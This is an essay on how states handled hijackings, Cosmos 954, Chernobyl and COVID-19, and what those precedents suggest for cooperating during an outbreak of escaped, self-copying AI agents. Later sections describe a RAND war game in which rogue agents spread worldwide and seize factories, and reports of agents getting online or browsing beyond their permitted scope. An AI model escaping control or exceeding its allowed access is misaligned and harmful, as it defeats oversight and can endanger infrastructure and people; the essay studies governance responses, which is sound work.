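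The Soviet Union joined ICAO in November 1970 and signed the Hague Convention on 16 December. Its delegates had argued for compulsory extradition, a stricter rule than the one the conference adopted. Moscow had an interest in protecting its crews, but it also wanted to stop its citizens from escaping on hijacked planes. That June, Soviet police had arrested a group, mostly Jews hoping to emigrate, who were planning to seize a plane in Leningrad. Washington mainly wanted to stop people from hijacking its planes to Cuba, so the two superpowers supported similar rules for different reasons.

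The Soviet Union did not get the Brazinskases back under the convention. They left prison in Turkey under an amnesty in 1974 and later settled in the United States, which never returned them.

The choice between extradition and prosecution suited both blocs. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Aircraft Hijackings and Other Criminal Acts Against Civil Aviation* (1983) lists Polish hijackers whom West Berlin courts sentenced in 1981 and 1982, usually to between one and five and a half years, with some sentences suspended. West Berlin could punish them without sending them back to Poland. Bulgaria sentenced men who had hijacked a plane from Turkey, a member of the opposing alliance, to three years, and Cyprus handed three hijackers to Yugoslavia, which jailed them. Far fewer states would probably have joined a treaty that required a particular sentence, or extradition every time.

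### How Washington and Havana made a deal

Cuba was the first to ask for an agreement to return hijackers. Between 1959 and 1961, opponents of Fidel Castro's new government diverted a dozen Cuban planes, mostly to Miami. The United States gave asylum to nine hijackers of one plane even though a guard had died in the takeover. When hijackers began taking American planes to Cuba in 1961, Havana offered to exchange hijackers as well as aircraft. The Kennedy administration accepted only the exchange of aircraft. Each government also suspected the other's agents of organising the hijackings.

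By 1969 the United States needed the deal on hijackers that it had earlier turned down. That September Cuba passed a law allowing it to return hijackers to countries that would do the same. According to *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Cuba told the United States in December that it was willing to work out an agreement, and President Nixon approved a draft in June 1970. Cuba never answered the draft. The draft treated both countries equally on paper, but Secretary of State William Rogers expected most hijackers arriving from Cuba to qualify for asylum in the United States.

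A violent hijacking helped break the deadlock. On 10 November 1972 three fugitives seized a Southern Airways jet, demanded $10 million and threatened to crash the plane into the nuclear facility at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They shot and wounded the co-pilot. When they reached Havana, Cuba arrested them and returned the $2 million they had collected. Within days Cuba publicly offered talks. It had little interest in hijackers who cared nothing for its revolution, and it was trying to repair relations with Latin American countries whose planes were also being diverted to Cuba.

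Washington agreed to talk through the Swiss embassy but insisted that its policy towards Cuba had not changed (Vallimarescu, *Memorandum From Serban Vallimarescu of the National Security Council Staff*, 1973). The two countries had had no diplomatic relations since 1961, so Switzerland represented the United States in Havana and Czechoslovakia represented Cuba in Washington. On 15 February 1973 the State Department exchanged notes with the Czechoslovak embassy, while Cuba's foreign minister exchanged notes with the Swiss ambassador (United Nations, *Exchange of notes constituting an agreement relating to hijacking of aircraft*, 1974). This meant that no American and Cuban official had to sign the same document. The two governments had used the Swiss in the same way for a refugee airlift in 1965 (Preece, *United States-Cuba Hijacking Agreement*).

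Each country promised to return hijackers or try them for the offence with the heaviest penalty, and to send back the aircraft, the passengers and any ransom. A country could be lenient only with hijackers who were wanted for strictly political reasons, were in imminent danger of death with no other way to escape, and had injured nobody and extorted no money. Cuba also got a commitment it badly wanted, that each side would severely punish anyone who used its territory to prepare violence against the other's planes or ships, as Cuban exiles in Florida had done.

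The agreement lasted until another attack destroyed the limited trust between the two governments. On 6 October 1976 a bomb brought down a Cuban airliner off Barbados, killing all 73 people on board. Suspicion fell on anti-Castro exiles, one of whom had worked for the CIA. Castro accused the CIA of the bombing, though nobody has shown that it ordered the attack. On 15 October, he announced that Cuba would end the agreement, which required six months' notice. The U.S. government learned of this from international broadcasts and called the decision "unjustified and arbitrary", according to the State Department's *Message From the Department of State to the Swiss Embassy in Havana*.

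### Why did hijackings fall?

Attempts to hijack American aircraft fell from 31 in 1972 to 2 in 1973. The United States began screening every airline passenger on 5 January 1973, and in February it required police at the checkpoints and concluded its hijacking agreement with Cuba.

*Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) analysed 826 hijacking attempts from 1947 to 1985. It estimated the combined effect of the three changes because it could not separate them. Its figures imply that the rate of new attempts fell by about 80% for flights from the United States and by about half for flights from other countries.

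Screening probably accounted for most of the drop in hijackings in the United States. Many hijackers in 1972 wanted money, and some parachuted out with it, so closing Cuba as a refuge would not have deterred them. Dugan and colleagues report an estimate by the economist William Landes that there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings of American planes between 1973 and 1976 without screening, if hijackers had also faced the same risk of capture as in 1972. The actual number was 11. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976*, Landes (1977) estimated that preventing each hijacking cost between $3.24 million and $9.25 million, not counting passengers' time. *The Skies Belong to Us* (Koerner, 2013) reports that airlines had used their political influence for years to block measures that might inconvenience customers.

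Cuba's role is harder to measure. Dugan and colleagues found that attempts to divert planes to Cuba fell by about a third after Cuba made hijacking a crime. But they dated that law to October 1970, and Cuba had passed it in September 1969, so the drop they measured may not be an effect of the law. Their method also links a January 1972 American screening order to fewer hijackings abroad but not in the United States. The order applied only to flights from American airports, so this link is probably a coincidence, which is a reason to be careful with their other estimates.

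The years after the agreement ended provide better evidence. The United States kept screening passengers, yet hijackings of its aircraft rose from 2 in 1976 to 11 in 1979 and 21 in 1980, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. Many of the 1980 hijackers were recent Cuban refugees who wanted to go home. Hijackers of this period often threatened to set fire to the plane with petrol from a plastic bottle, which a metal detector would miss. In September 1980 Cuba sent two hijackers back to the United States, where a court sentenced them to 40 years. Hijackings fell to 7 the next year. The mass arrival of refugees had also stopped by then, so Cuba's decision may not fully explain the drop. Still, refuge in Cuba evidently mattered even with passenger screening in place.

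The evidence that the treaties reduced hijackings is weakest. The Hague Convention took effect in October 1971, but there were 30 hijackings of foreign aircraft both that year and the next. The drop from 49 to 30 came between 1970 and 1971, after states had signed the convention but before it bound them. Jordan's expulsion of Palestinian armed groups in the same period may explain part of the drop. The treaties may have mattered mostly by ending the idea that hijacking was an acceptable way to escape, an effect that yearly counts can't isolate.

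Hijackers also copied each other. Holden, cited by Dugan and colleagues, estimated that each successful hijacking in the United States led on average to 0.75 further attempts if it was for transport and two if it was for ransom. The success rate had fallen steeply by 1972, so there were fewer successes to copy even before universal screening began.

### Where cooperation failed

Some governments continued to shelter hijackers. Hijackers took two American planes to Algiers in 1972, and Algeria returned the aircraft and the ransoms but let the hijackers stay. In March 1981 hijackers opposed to Pakistan's government took an airliner to Kabul and then to Damascus. They shot a passenger dead and surrendered after more than 12 days, once Pakistan had released 54 prisoners, and Pakistan never got to try them.

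The conventions contain no penalty for a country that ignores them. The United States and Canada wanted a further treaty that would let states jointly suspend flights to such countries. Opponents, including the Soviet Union, argued that only the UN Security Council could impose sanctions, and a 1973 conference in Rome ended without agreement. Shortly before it opened, Israeli fighters forced a Lebanese airliner to land in Israel while looking for a Palestinian leader. The incident drew attention away from private hijackers and towards the actions of states.

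In Bonn in 1978, seven large industrial democracies made a political commitment, weaker than a treaty, to stop flights to countries that neither extradited nor prosecuted hijackers. They invoked it against Afghanistan in 1981 over the hijacked Pakistani airliner, and Britain, France and West Germany ended their air agreements with Afghanistan. Afghanistan was an easy target because few people flew there. Stopping flights to a large economy would have hurt the seven countries much more.

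The rule also worked badly when investigators suspected a state. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, the United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents. Libya argued that the Montreal Convention let it try them at home. Few people outside Libya trusted a government to prosecute its own agents fairly, and the Security Council imposed sanctions in 1992. Libya handed the men over only in 1999, for trial by a Scottish court in the Netherlands.

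### Would the same conditions hold for AI agents?

Washington refused an anti-hijacking deal with Cuba when most hijacked planes were flying to Miami, and wanted one when they were flying to Havana. The two governments reached an agreement only after both saw hijackers as a danger. Governments could come to share that view much faster in an AI agent outbreak, because copies would spread to vulnerable computers regardless of a country's politics. But the harm could be very uneven. If copies ran on one country's computers without causing harm there while attacking hospitals in another, the first government might feel no more urgency than Washington did in 1961.

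Cooperation also depended on the hijackers not acting for a state. American suspicion of Havana had faded by the late 1960s, when a congressional subcommittee heard no testimony that Cuba was promoting the hijackings. This made it easier to treat Cuba as a partner. In 1976 Cuba came to suspect the United States, and that suspicion ended the agreement. In an outbreak of AI agents, investigators may need weeks to rule out state involvement, and may never do so if the agents run on an open-weight model. An early joint finding that no state appeared to be directing the agents would therefore be very valuable, even if it left open who had released them.

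The demand on each government was narrow. Cuba didn't have to change its political system, and the United States didn't have to lift its embargo. Nixon checked with Rogers that the agreement would not normalise relations. Governments could make a similarly narrow demand during an AI agent outbreak, such as requiring each country to remove the copies of the agent it learns about or let others help. A demand to inspect a country's AI laboratories would be far broader and would probably meet the same resistance as the sanctions treaty.

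The Hague rule of "extradite or prosecute" would help against criminals who release agents on purpose. Russia, which won't surrender its citizens to foreign courts, could comply by trying them itself. The rule wouldn't help if the agents escaped by accident or nobody could find who released them. A closer equivalent for agents might be "remove or hand over", under which a government that found a copy would either delete it and share a record of how it worked, or give foreign investigators the disk. This would leave the government some choice, as the Hague rule does, without requiring a culprit.

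It was also easy to check whether countries complied. Everyone knew where a hijacked plane had landed, and the passengers could describe what happened next. But if an AI agent copies itself onto a country's networks, the government can plausibly say that it hasn't found the copies or has already deleted them, and other countries may have no way to tell.

Screening worked because every passenger had to pass through a gate, so the United States could protect most of its flights even while Algeria sheltered hijackers. The internet has no comparable gate. Countries could still reduce the number of copies of an AI agent on their own machines without universal cooperation, but a single refuge would matter more if they aimed to remove every copy, because success would then depend on the least cooperative country.

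## How have states treated the country where an accident began?

An escaped AI agent would be closer to an industrial accident than to a hijacking, because hijackers mean to do harm. States have treated the country where an accident began in very different ways. The Soviet Union paid part of Canada's clean-up bill after a Soviet satellite fell there in 1978. It paid its neighbours nothing after the Chernobyl explosion of 1986, but it signed two new treaties with many of them within five months. China and the United States still disagree over how COVID-19 began, about seven years after the first cases.

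### Cosmos 954

Cosmos 954 was a Soviet naval spy satellite powered by a small nuclear reactor. On 24 January 1978 it broke up over Canada and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the fragments that searchers recovered were radioactive, some of them lethally so, according to the Canadian statement of claim in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). (JAXA is Japan's space agency, which keeps a collection of space law.)

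Moscow had expected the satellite to come down that day but had not warned Canada. The United States offered help within minutes, and Canada accepted immediately. Later that day the Soviet ambassador offered to send specialists and said that any pollution would be slight. Canadian officials replied that they urgently needed answers about the reactor. The most useful answers came on 31 May, six weeks after the first and most expensive phase of the search ended. The satellite's military purpose probably explains the delay.

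Canada based its claim mainly on a 1972 convention that makes the launching state "absolutely liable" for damage its space objects cause on the ground. Canada therefore only had to show that the debris was Soviet and what the damage had cost. A Soviet representative had already conceded at a UN committee in February 1978 that the debris was Soviet. Canada also argued that the satellite had violated its sovereignty simply by entering its airspace.

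The search and clean-up cost almost C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, leaving out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway, and did not ask for interest, according to *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal. The two governments met three times in 1980, and in April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without expressly admitting legal liability. The payment was about half of the claim and a fifth of the full cost.

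Canada's claim counts as blame under the earlier test because Canada declared another state legally responsible. But both countries had joined the convention before the accident, so they had little to argue about except the amount of compensation. A similar treaty for AI agents would need to define clearly which country is the equivalent of the launching state. For an escaped agent, that might be the country where the developer was running it.

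### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Moscow disclosed the accident nearly three days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The delay angered many Western governments. Even so, on 26 September the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents by consensus, and the Soviet Union, the United States and 48 other countries signed them at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

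The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a country to notify the agency and the states that might be affected when an accident releases radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The country must report the time, place and nature of the accident. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* requires each country to tell the agency which experts and equipment it could offer in an emergency, but lets it decide whether to send them when another country asks.

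Negotiators finished both texts in four months, partly because the notification convention built on IAEA guidelines from 1984, which the Soviet Union had helped to draft. Those guidelines had not made Moscow report Chernobyl promptly. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, said the new text would be different because it imposed an obligation.

The conventions left out a good deal. Countries do not have to report nuclear weapons accidents, though the five nuclear-armed states promised to disclose any that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. A country that shares information may insist that other governments keep it confidential. The Netherlands proposed that governments report every accident that set off an emergency response outside the plant, and the conference referred this to the IAEA's board for later discussion.

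Neither convention required the Soviet Union to pay. Western European governments put their losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly from contaminated food. The Soviet government replied that the food restrictions had been unnecessary and that no international mechanism existed for deciding who was liable. The second point was largely true for the Soviet Union, because it had not joined either of the nuclear liability treaties written in the 1960s.

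Leaving out liability probably made the notification convention easier to agree, though it left Western European farmers to bear the cost. The Soviet Union could sign without agreeing to pay for the damage. Other countries with nuclear plants also wanted to restore public confidence in nuclear power, and few would have been eager to accept open-ended liability for their own reactors.

A similar convention for AI agents would need a better trigger for reporting. The head of the Soviet delegation said that Moscow had been slow because it did not understand the scale of the accident or realise that contamination would cross the border. If that was true, a duty to report only releases likely to cross borders might not have produced an earlier warning. OpenAI gave much the same reason for its 29-day delay in the Medicare case. The Dutch proposal would have avoided this problem, because a government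 knows when it has sent emergency crews outside the plant. An equivalent rule for AI agents would require reporting any agent found running outside its developer's systems, whether or not it had reached another country.

### The dispute over the origin of COVID-19

In early January 2020, Chinese scientists put the genome of the new virus in a public database, which helped others develop vaccines quickly, according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). China was much less open with evidence about where the virus came from. People fighting the virus needed the genome, while the early patients' samples and laboratory records mattered mostly to people looking for the cause. The two kinds of information were therefore partly separable, unlike the contents of an AI developer's logs.

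Australia's foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent international inquiry in April 2020. China's ambassador soon suggested that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian beef and wine. In May China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs and put duties of about 80% on Australian barley. By the end of the year it had also imposed duties on wine and informally blocked coal, lobsters and timber.

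China described its restrictions on Australian goods as ordinary trade and health measures, and its barley investigation had begun in 2018, before Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. But in November 2020 the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances that included this call. China lifted most of the restrictions in 2023 and 2024.

In the same week that it imposed the barley duties, China supported a World Health Assembly resolution that called for an independent review of the international response and asked the WHO to look for the virus's animal source. Beijing evidently objected less to an inquiry by an organisation it belonged to than to one proposed by Australia, an American ally, while Washington was blaming China.

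The WHO's investigations have not settled how the COVID-19 pandemic began. Its joint report with China in March 2021 concluded that the virus had most likely reached people from bats through another animal. After more than three years of work, a group of 27 experts reported in June 2025 that the available evidence suggested an animal origin. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that "all hypotheses must remain on the table", including a laboratory leak.

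Tedros said that China had not provided hundreds of viral sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reports that the WHO also asked other governments for their intelligence reports on the virus's origin and received none. So the governments that accused China of hiding evidence were also withholding some, presumably to protect their sources.

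The US government has gone further than the evidence supports on the origin of COVID-19. In 2025 it replaced some of its COVID-19 information websites with the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), a page that presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. US intelligence agencies have reached no definitive conclusion, according to Çebi Demir's *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (2026). Most virologists who study the question favour an animal origin, according to NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026). Their best evidence is that the earliest known cases cluster around a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals. Critics reply that doctors may have looked hardest for cases there, and nobody has found an infected animal from the market.

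The World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but countries can't begin ratifying it until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* (2026). Countries missed the first deadline, in May 2026. After more talks in November, they said they would finish the annex in time for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

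This delay comes mainly from a disagreement between richer and poorer countries, not from the origins dispute. Richer countries want laboratories to upload pathogen data quickly to a database that scientists can easily use. Poorer countries, which waited for vaccines during the pandemic, want a guaranteed share of whatever companies develop from the data. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, found that the September round had also left open which laboratories and databases would take part.

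Governments could have the same argument over AI agents. A poor country that handed over the disk of an infected server might reasonably ask for free use of the detection tools that a security company built from it.

### Why did the three cases turn out so differently?

| | Cosmos 954 | Chernobyl | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the source became clear | The same day | Within three days | Still disputed |
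| Technical body | None; Canada tested the debris itself | IAEA | WHO, without much of the data |
| What the origin state admitted | The satellite was Soviet | The reactor had exploded | No agreed cause to admit |
| Relations at the time | Cold War | Cold War | US–China rivalry |
| Harm | No known deaths, C$14 million in costs | 31 deaths by September 1986, large losses in Western Europe | At least 20 million deaths, over $10 trillion |
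| Outcome | C$3 million paid | Two conventions, no compensation | Trade measures, accusations and an unfinished treaty |

Three accidents are too few to tell five possible causes apart, especially since COVID-19 differs from the other two on nearly all of them. But rivalry seems to explain the least. The Cold War was at least as hostile as US-China relations in 2020, yet the Soviet Union settled one case and signed treaties after the other.

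Rivalry between states may do more damage when the facts are unclear. In March 2020 President Trump was calling Covid-19 the "Chinese virus", while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan. Neither claim would have been much use if the source had been as easy to identify as a burning reactor.

Moscow probably admitted where the harm had come from largely because the evidence was strong. One satellite fragment carried Cyrillic lettering, and fallout from Chernobyl was setting off alarms in Sweden. In both cases, Moscow refused to admit that it owed anything for the harm. China may have had nothing comparable to admit, since the virus may have come from an animal rather than a laboratory. If it did come from a laboratory, no outsider has been able to prove it.

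After Chernobyl, governments could cooperate without a complete explanation of the accident because they needed to agree only on where the radiation came from. In August 1986 Soviet experts told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the reactor's operators were mainly at fault. In 1992, when the conventions had been in force for years, the agency's advisers revised that account and gave more weight to flaws in the reactor's design.

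A technical body helps only if it has the evidence. The WHO had the expertise, but it could not make China or the accusing governments share what they knew. The IAEA was in a stronger position mainly because the Soviet Union, which could no longer deny the accident, told it what had happened.

States are probably also less willing to admit fault when the harm is larger, because they could owe more compensation. The Soviet Union could afford C$3 million, but no government could pay for 20 million deaths, so any Chinese official who conceded a laboratory accident would be accepting a debt with no obvious limit. In an AI agent outbreak, states may likewise be most reluctant to admit the worst accidents.

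I would guess that early, undeniable proof mattered most. If so, an agent's escape from a developer that kept good logs and released them would resemble Cosmos 954. An incident involving an agent built on an open-weight model would be more like COVID-19, because the agent might not have been released where investigators found the earliest copies.

### Chatham House's four factors

In their paper for Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues offer a more general explanation. They ask when a crisis leads to effective international rules, and list four factors:

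- **Framing:** whether people see the event as an isolated failure or as a shared threat that needs an exceptional response.
- **Legitimate authority:** whether other people accept the officials or experts who take charge. If they don't, the response stalls.
- **Existing pathways:** whether there are already laws, forums or emergency procedures through which to act.
- **Aligned incentives:** whether enough of the important players want the change to last.

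Chernobyl fits these conditions fairly well. The fallout made the threat hard to ignore, the IAEA gave both blocs a place to negotiate, the 1984 guidelines supplied much of the treaty text, and nuclear countries shared an interest in reassuring the public. Chernobyl also provides the strongest case for preparing documents in advance, as Wilkinson and colleagues recommend for AI.

COVID-19 fits this explanation less well. The WHO declared an international emergency in January 2020, and governments treated the disease as a crisis. The WHO also had binding health regulations and decades of experience, so pathways for cooperation existed, at least on paper, but the response still fragmented. Wilkinson and colleagues say the WHO was already weak and had no means of enforcement. But the IAEA could not force the Soviet Union to report anything in 1986 either, so the lack of enforcement does not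 by itself explain the fragmented response.

Canada obtained a payment over Cosmos 954 with only one of the four factors. Few people outside Canada saw the incident as a crisis, and no new authority took charge, but the 1972 convention was enough. Wilkinson and colleagues are interested in new rules, and Canada was using an old one, so this isn't a direct counterexample. But it suggests that a good existing treaty can largely resolve a case when the harm is small and its source is clear.

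The paper's list of four factors also changes. Its later summary says that crises lead to lasting rules most easily when they harm all the major powers equally. Yet Chernobyl produced two conventions, although it harmed the Soviet Union and Europe far more than the United States or China. COVID-19 hit every major power and produced much less agreement. The paper also attributes the response to the 2008 financial crisis partly to "epistemic clarity", meaning that people understood what had happened. This factor wasn't among the original four, but it distinguishes these three accidents better than any of them.

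The factors are also too loose to predict much. Observers can usually tell before a crisis whether a forum or a draft treaty exists, but they will find it much harder to tell whether governments will accept an expert body's authority, or whether their incentives will align once they start blaming each other. If the only evidence of aligned incentives is that states cooperated, the factor doesn't explain why they did. The four factors work better as a checklist for preparation, which is largely how Wilkinson and colleagues use them.

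For AI agents, I would add preserving evidence to that checklist. The Wuhan authorities closed and disinfected the market on 1 January 2020, and researchers have no samples from the live raccoon dogs that traders had been selling there. Cleaning the market was sensible in an outbreak, as deleting every copy of an agent would be. But governments could first copy the disks of the earliest infected machines and leave the copies with a body that both the victims and the suspected country of origin accept. This would take an engineer a few hours per machine and would be impossible after the machines were wiped.

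## What would Washington and Beijing do in the first days?

In the first days of an outbreak, each government would probably protect its own networks before working with the other, because neither would know whether the other had released the agents. The best evidence comes from games in which American officials and analysts played out such a crisis. Since then the two governments have agreed to create an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but have not publicly explained how it would work.

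### The Robot Insurgency games

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional crisis that RAND, an American research organisation, ran as a game four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth game had government experience, compared with one of the 12 in the third.

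In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible, and the players must advise the president on a response.

In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

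In the first turn, every group discussed who was behind the attack. Their preferred response depended on the answer:

| Whom players suspected | What they wanted to do | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Welcome member |
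| Rogue agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the spread | Necessary partner |

The players thought these responses were incompatible. A government can't easily send forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing to help shut down infected networks. Mobilising conflicts with containment more than public blame does, because it would give Beijing a reason to stop its engineers from helping at all.

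Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed the players towards more aggressive responses. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that mobilising against an innocent China would do 100 units of harm, and that treating a guilty China as a partner would do 60. Mobilising then does less expected harm only if the chance that China is guilty exceeds 62.5% (100 divided by 160). If officials expect a second wave of attacks, they may estimate the harm of treating a guilty China as a partner at 150, which lowers the threshold to 40%. Officials who thought China 50% likely to be guilty would now mobilise, although they had learned nothing new about who did it.

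The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications
- isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised
- preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

A country can take all these steps mostly at home, but they would still be difficult. The players doubted that the US government could carry out a large shutdown, which would require help from the companies that make and run the machines, including foreign ones. A call to Beijing also seems to belong on this list. It could start cooperation if China were innocent, and Washington could use it to deliver a warning if China were guilty.

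In the second turn, players in all four games said that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital. They wished the two governments had set up a back channel beforehand. They also wanted ways to attack the agents, and their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Beijing could easily mistake such an attack for the start of a war. Players in one game pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telecommunications networks, so governments would need a separate, trusted way to talk.

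### What the games can't show

Four games are weak evidence about what a real American government would do. Each lasted two hours, the players didn't prepare, and the deaths were fictional. Smith and colleagues list the issues players raised but not how many players favoured each option, so readers can't tell how close any group came to recommending military action.

The players also got a confirmed answer after a week, whereas the United States took seven months to make a formal accusation over WannaCry. A real committee might have to spend many more weeks in the situation the players faced in the first turn, when the pressure to choose wrongly is greatest.

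The largest gap is that nobody played China. The games suggest how Americans might treat Beijing, but not how Beijing would react to an American mobilisation, or what its leaders would think if Chinese power plants failed and the agents responsible turned out to run on an American model. No similar exercise with Chinese or European officials in the main roles appears to be public. Intelligence Rising, a strategy game that Cambridge researchers helped to design, has players act as governments and companies, but it is mainly about the race to build advanced AI.

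A scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing has proposed that the United States and China hold joint or parallel exercises. Parallel exercises would be easier to arrange, because neither government would have to reveal its plans to the other during the exercise. If they exchanged summaries afterwards, each could learn which of its precautions the other would see as a threat.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

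The two countries had last held official AI talks in May 2024, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should talk about AI again, a Chinese spokesman confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The incident channel resulted from Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

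Each government published its own account of the September agreement. The American wording below comes from a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
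| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

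The difference in wording is a minor problem. An official could use it as an excuse not to report a small model running on hacked television boxes, since researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. But the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general. The bigger problem is that neither text defines "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

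Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pushed for the channel in talks before the summit, described the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

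Officials were supposed to work out the channel's details at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November (Khaleej Times, *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety*, 2026). The public results were general. The Chinese account of Trump's meeting with Xi promised more cooperation on AI (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither account explained when either side would use the incident channel or who would answer it.

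Both governments now have to worry about accidents involving agents from their own countries. In October investigators reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division said some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways during evaluations of other companies' models, and that it had found no deliberate targeting. American security firms say models from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, have also found ways to get online when they shouldn't have. If an escaped agent could come from either country, each government has more reason to want a rule that treats escapes as accidents.

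The agreement also depends a lot on the two leaders. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that "we'll never have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge. Days earlier, his administration had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to technology. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could settle the details there, though disputes over chips and trade will probably take up much of their time.

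### How earlier hotlines worked

Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet leadership that American planes were flying towards the USS Liberty, a ship that Israel had attacked. The message was useful because Soviet commanders could already see the planes and might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

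In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to tell the other at once about an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon had to make every effort to render it harmless. Each also promised to give notice if its warning systems picked up unidentified objects, and to act in ways that reduced the chance of being misread. No accident of this kind is publicly known to have tested the agreement.

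The word "unexplained" is the most useful part of the 1971 agreement for AI agents, because it means a government doesn't have to know what happened, or admit fault, before it calls. The developer or the authorities might need weeks to find out why an agent escaped, but they would know within hours that it was running somewhere it shouldn't be.

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on similar links for cyber incidents. One connected the two countries' computer emergency teams, and another connected senior officials at the White House and the Russian Security Council. They also decided to send cyber notifications through the centres that already handled nuclear messages. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used this last link to warn Russia against interfering in the coming US election. American officials described the reply as noncommittal. The link carried the accusation,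 but a hotline can't make an accused government confess or stop.

Phone lines between the American and Chinese militaries have a mixed record. In October 2020 the most senior American officer, General Mark Milley, called his Chinese counterpart to say that no attack was coming, because American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared one. But on 4 February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. His ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Beijing had made taking the call conditional on American behaviour, which makes the line unreliable in an emergency.

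The balloon case is a worrying precedent for an agent outbreak because the two sides disagreed about what had happened. Beijing said the balloon was a civilian craft that had blown off course, and Washington said it was a spy balloon. A government whose agents had turned up in the other country's networks might likewise call the event an accident, and stop taking calls if the other government disagreed. Xinhua reported, however, that the September 2026 agreement includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

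Daily use would help to protect the new channel. American and Russian nuclear centres exchanged routine notices for years, so their staff knew that the line worked and who was at the other end. Washington and Beijing could exchange similar notices about small AI incidents, such as an agent scanning the other country's websites. If one government then stopped answering, the other would notice before a crisis.

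### What remains unsettled

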